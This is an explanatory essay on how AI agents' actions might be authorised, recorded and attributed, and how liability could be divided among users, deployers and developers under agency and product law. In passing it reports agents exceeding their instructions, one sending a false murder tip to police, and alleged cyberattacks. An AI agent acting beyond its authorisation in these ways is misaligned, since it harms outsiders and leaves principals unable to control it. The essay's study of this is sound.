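Suppose a company's agent orders lunch for a Friday meeting from a caterer that has never dealt with the company. With the kinds of infrastructure that researchers have proposed, the purchase could go as follows:

1. A registry confirms that the company exists and issues a credential linking the agent to it. The registry signs the credential with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Changing the company's name on the credential would make the signature invalid.
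2. The company signs an authorisation that lets this agent spend up to $400 on lunch for Friday. The authorisation expires at noon on Thursday.
3. The agent signs an order for 20 lunches at $19 each, or $380 in total, and sends it with the credential and the authorisation. The caterer checks the signatures, the amount and the expiry time, and confirms that the company hasn't withdrawn its permission.
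4. The caterer and the agent record the order, the delivery and the payment. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, a short code that a program calculates from the entry's contents.
5. If there is a dispute, both sides give these documents to a platform, an arbitrator or a court.

The hashes make changes to the record detectable. If the caterer later changed $380 to $480, the hash in the next entry would no longer match. The caterer could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, so the two sides should exchange the latest hash after each entry or deposit it with someone else. This protects existing entries, but it can't show that an entry was true when it was written or that nobody left something out.

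The documents settle some disputes better than others.

| Complaint | What the documents show | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The company denies ordering lunch | It authorised the agent, which signed the order | The company |
| The agent ordered 40 lunches for $760 | The caterer could see the $400 limit | The caterer, at least for the excess |
| The agent ordered 20 lunches, but only 12 people were coming | The order was within the limit | The company, which may have a claim against the agent's supplier |
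| A thief used the agent's key | Every signature is valid | Whoever failed to protect the key, if anyone can establish that |
| The lunches never arrived | The caterer accepted the order | Unclear without other evidence, such as a receipt signed at the door |

The second case depends on agency law, which covers acts that one person, the agent, performs for another, the principal. Hadfield and Koh explain that a principal is normally bound only by acts within its agent's actual or apparent authority. Apparent authority is what the other side could reasonably believe the principal had allowed. The caterer could argue that 40 lunches looked like an ordinary order if it had never seen the limit, but not if it had checked the authorisation.

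Payment companies have built parts of this process. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, buyers sign the final basket if they are present, or sign instructions in advance if they are not, with limits such as a maximum price. The following month, Visa announced a protocol that helps shops distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated visitors. A signed basket is better evidence than a spending limit because it shows that the buyer approved the specific purchase. But buyers who have to approve every basket save less time by using an agent, and they may stop reading what they sign.

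### What each proposal would prove

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) separates three functions that one credential could combine. Identity binding verifies someone's identity and links it to an agent or its actions. For example, when an agent makes an internet phone call, the call could carry the identity of the person controlling the agent. Certification provides assurance about how an agent behaves. An agent ID holds information about one particular copy of an agent.

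Two other designs try to establish what software is running. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) verifies the operator with a biometric check, stores identities on a blockchain and uses cryptographic proofs to show which program ran and what it executed. This should prevent an operator from registering one program and running another. But the program file serves as the agent's identity, so an update would create a new agent unless the registry linked the two versions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines an agent's identity by four layers: its software, its usual behaviour, cryptographic proof, and a link to the people who own it or delegated authority to it. An agent could then keep its link to an owner even if its software changed.

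None of this shows that the principal had the right to give the agent permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether its authority is valid. For example, an employee with a $500 spending limit might have the password to an account that allows purchases of up to $50,000. An agent using that password would pass every technical check on a $20,000 order, even though the employee had no right to approve the order.

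The paper's own design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, therefore checks legal authority before an act. A registry links each agent to one or more legally recognised people or companies. A machine-readable legal document sets out what the agent may do and can incorporate the laws and court decisions that apply at the time. Software checks each proposed act against this document and records the result. The principal can withdraw the agent's authority. In the employee's case, the check could stop the $20,000 order if the document contained the $500 limit.

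A spending limit is easy to check this way, but deciding whether a substitute dish is "reasonable" requires interpretation. If a language model does the interpreting, it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the judges that misread flight-booking records. The paper lists drafting these documents and dealing with outsiders among the design's limits. It leaves a formal threat model and tests of whether the design works to later research.

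| Proposal | What it would prove | What it leaves open | Cost to privacy and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding and registration | Who is linked to the agent | Whether the agent acted within its authority | Someone holds a record of each agent's owner, and people without accepted documents may be unable to register |
| *Binding Agent ID* | Who operated which program, and what it executed | Whether the act was lawful | Operators need a biometric check |
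| Payment authorisation | Which purchase or spending limit the buyer approved | Whether the goods arrived and were what the buyer wanted | Payment companies learn more about the purchase and can decide which agents to accept |
| Legal check before an act | Whether the act fitted the rules in the agent's legal document | Whether the document states the law correctly | The system records every checked act, and unregistered agents may lose access |

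If the Philadelphia police form had required agents to label themselves, the police could have rejected their tips or reviewed them separately. But someone planning fraud would remove the label, so platforms need a way to restrict unlabelled agents without locking out people who have no credential.

### Privacy and the life of a record

Companies that sell identity systems for agents commonly require every agent to have a verified human or organisation behind it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) objects that this makes accountability depend on revealing who people are. An agent might buy medicine, book a clinic appointment or look for a divorce lawyer. If every business learned who the agent was acting for, people would give up privacy in every transaction so that someone could trace the few that went wrong.

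The paper's alternative is part of a national identity system for agents in China. The businesses an agent deals with don't learn who is behind it, and only an authority with legal authorisation can find out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* likewise notes that an identity can be linked to an agent without being made public. Such a system could also support the certified pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick proposed, which stop cheats from returning under new names.

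The protection depends on the authority that can lift it, and a government could misuse that power to identify its critics. Victims of small violations face the opposite problem. A caterer owed $380 may find that no authority will identify the buyer for such a sum, or that doing so costs more than the debt. A deposit that pays small claims without revealing the buyer's name would help, but it would exclude people who can't afford one.

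Hadfield and Koh also ask how long a record should last, and whether a single accidental breach should permanently exclude an agent. Long records make it harder for agents to escape past cheating, but they can also lead buyers to favour a few agents with long, good histories over newer ones that are just as good. If agents could sell their records, as companies can sell an established name, an agent that bought one might gain a reputation it hadn't earned. One solution is to keep the evidence for as long as someone could bring a claim, but show trading partners only recent violations.

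### Who should pay

Several parties may contribute to one violation. In the lunch example, the company that wants lunch is the user, the business offering the ordering agent is the deployer, and the company that trained the model is the developer. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls this a problem of many hands, because each party can blame the others or the agent's autonomy.

The case for making users pay is that they choose the task, receive the benefit and are often the easiest party for a victim to find. Having to pay also gives them a reason to set clear limits for the agent. But users can seldom judge how safe a model is. In Project Deal, users didn't notice when a weaker model got them worse prices. A private user may also be unable to pay for a large loss.

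Deployers decide which tools an agent has, what it can do without approval and what it records. They can therefore prevent many violations at little cost. However, they can't change a model they rent, and some are small companies that a single large claim could bankrupt.

Developers can test a model before release and correct a fault in every copy at once. Large developers can also afford to compensate victims. But a developer may know nothing about the instructions a deployer added. If developers had to pay for every misuse, they might restrict their models even for customers who use them carefully.

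Kolt suggests dividing liability according to how well each party could have prevented the harm and whether that party has the resources to remedy it. This makes more sense than asking only who controlled the agent, because a rule based on control rewards operators for not supervising their agents.

Suppose an agent causes an outsider a loss of $10,000 in 3% of its jobs. Its operator can cut this to 1% by spending $50 per job on supervision. The expected loss per job falls from $300 to $100, so supervision saves $150 per job after its own cost. The table shows what a selfish operator expects to pay per job under three rules.

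| Rule | With supervision | Without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| The operator pays for every loss | $150 | $300 |
| The operator pays only if it controlled the agent | $150 | $0 |
| Only the agent pays, from $1,000 that its operator gave it | $60 | $30 |

Only the first rule makes supervision worthwhile for the operator. Under the second, the operator becomes liable by supervising the agent. The third treats the agent as a legal person with its own assets, like a company. Victims could claim against those assets without proving which person was at fault, but the operator would lose at most $1,000 of a $10,000 loss. With these numbers, the agent would need more than $2,500 in assets to give its operator a reason to supervise it, and $10,000 or insurance to compensate victims fully. An insurer could demand supervision in return for cover, but requiring large deposits would shut out small operators.

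The argument for strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm regardless of fault, is that victims can rarely show what went wrong inside a model. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that if deployers can't trace, limit and insure their exposure, strict liability could discourage them from using agents at all. That would be a loss where agents are useful and mostly safe, but it might be the right result for an agent whose operator can't keep it from causing serious harm.

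Careful parties can also face bad incentives. Kolt considers a rule that would hold an agent built for one field, such as medicine, to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. This seems fair, but it might lead large developers to leave specialised agents to companies with fewer resources, whose products could be less safe.

### Foreseeability and the law

Courts often limit liability to foreseeable harm. Hadfield and Koh note that even strict product liability usually has exceptions for events a manufacturer couldn't foresee or control. An operator could therefore argue that nobody expected its agent to send a false murder tip.

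*Law at the Speed of AI* replies that courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it happened. Agents have exceeded their instructions in enough published incidents that operators should expect it to happen again. On this view, an agent's unpredictability doesn't excuse the harm, and operators should take more precautions because of it. The argument is strong when a company gives an agent internet access without limiting what it may submit. It is weaker when an agent causes a kind of harm that nobody has reported before, or when the operator followed the best available precautions.

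In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, in *Mobley v Workday*, a US court allowed a claim that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The supplier of a tool may therefore face a claim alongside the business that uses it, though the court did not decide whether Workday was liable.

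California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about its safety practices. The case will test how much care the law requires of a developer that runs its own agents. It may be less useful for judging a developer whose customer gives an agent bad instructions.

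The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would not cover the incidents of that summer. Claimants have to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after sale. A developer can't escape liability merely because its agent learned the harmful behaviour later.

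The directive also lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, and requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The presumption can be rebutted, but it gives developers a reason to hand over an agent's logs even when they are embarrassing. It does less to make them keep detailed logs, because they only have to disclose evidence they already have.

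Most disputes over an agent's purchases would fall outside the directive. It entitles individuals to compensation for harm such as injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses. A caterer left with 40 unpaid lunches would have to rely on contract and agency law, which vary between countries. For that claim, the signed authorisation showing the $400 limit would matter more than whether the agent was defective.
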